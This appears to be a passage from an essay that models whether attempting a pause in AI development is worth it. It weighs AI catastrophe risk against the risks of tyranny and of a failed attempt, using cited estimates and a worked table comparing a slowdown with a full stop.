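Suppose a pause has a chance s of working, and the risk of an AI catastrophe without it is a. A working pause removes a share r of that risk but adds a new risk t, for instance of permanent tyranny. A failed attempt adds a risk f, because it might backfire. The attempt is worthwhile if it reduces the total chance of catastrophe. If ar is larger than t, this requires s to be greater than f/(ar − t + f). If ar is smaller than t, no chance of success is high enough, because even a working pause would add more risk than it removed.

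Belrose put the risk from failed alignment at 1 to 2 percent and the chance of tyranny, if a global pause worked, at 30 to 40 percent. Even if the pause removed all the AI risk and a failed attempt did no harm, success would lower the risk from failed alignment by about 1.5 percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by at least 30. Her opposition to a pause therefore doesn't depend on thinking one is unlikely. On these figures, she should still oppose it even if the 2026 incidents led her to raise her estimate of the AI risk tenfold, to 15 percent.

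The table shows how the required chance of success changes with the other numbers. All the values of r and f are illustrative, and so are the values of t, except in the two rows that use Belrose's figure. Amodei's range is his estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation.

| Assumptions | a | r | t | f | Chance of success needed |
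|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's figures, with the kindest r and f | 0.015 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Low end of Amodei's range | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | None is high enough |
| High end of Amodei's range | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 21% |
| An even chance of catastrophe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 9% |
| The same, with a nearly harmless failure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.5% |
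| Soares's risk with Belrose's tyranny | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 12% |

The negotiator from the opening example, who gives a two-year pause a 20 percent chance, would support an attempt if she thought AI had an even chance of causing a catastrophe. The analyst gives the pause about a 1 percent chance, so he would oppose an attempt if failure added 2 percentage points of risk but support it if failure added only a tenth of a point. A tenth of a point may fit his forecast better, because he mostly expects the US government never to want a pause. An attempt that fails for that reason uses up little more than some campaigners' time, while a treaty that collapses after a year of secret cheating could do far more damage.

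Critics can also dispute t. David Manheim complained that Belrose hadn't said what kind of agreement she meant, since a world body with its own military is much more dangerous than an ordinary treaty with inspectors. She replied that an ordinary treaty was possible but that a working pause would very likely need global governance. Her 30 percent looks much too high for a two-year pause between two countries. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would create some paths to authoritarian rule but fewer than the current race does, which would make t negative. If t is −0.05, r is 0.5 and f is 0.02, even someone who puts the AI risk at 5 percent should favour an attempt with a 21 percent chance of working.

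The numbers are not independent. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that some AI dangers call for tighter control and others, such as concentration of power, call for spreading the technology more widely. Stricter enforcement of a pause would probably raise both r and t, so a government can't simply choose the strictest design.

The formula also assumes that all the harms are equally bad, so one percentage point of permanent tyranny cancels out one point of extinction. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction should count only half of t. The formula leaves out the benefits that a pause would delay, too. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of death at 0.75 percent. For someone who considers only people alive today, waiting two years for an AI that could have prevented those deaths adds 1.5 points to t. In the row with an even chance of catastrophe,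 this raises the chance of success needed from 9 to about 10 percent.

Campaigners choosing between policies should compare the gains from each, because the policy most likely to be adopted isn't always the best choice. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

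Suppose the AI risk is 50 percent. A slowdown has a 50 percent chance of working and removes 10 percent of the risk, with a t of 0.01 and an f of 0.005. A full stop has a 10 percent chance of working and removes 60 percent of the risk, with a t of 0.05 and an f of 0.02. The slowdown gains about 1.8 percentage points and the stop about 0.7. If the slowdown removes only 2 percent of the risk, as Häggström's metaphor suggests, it loses 0.25 percentage points, and the stop is the better choice even though it will probably fail.
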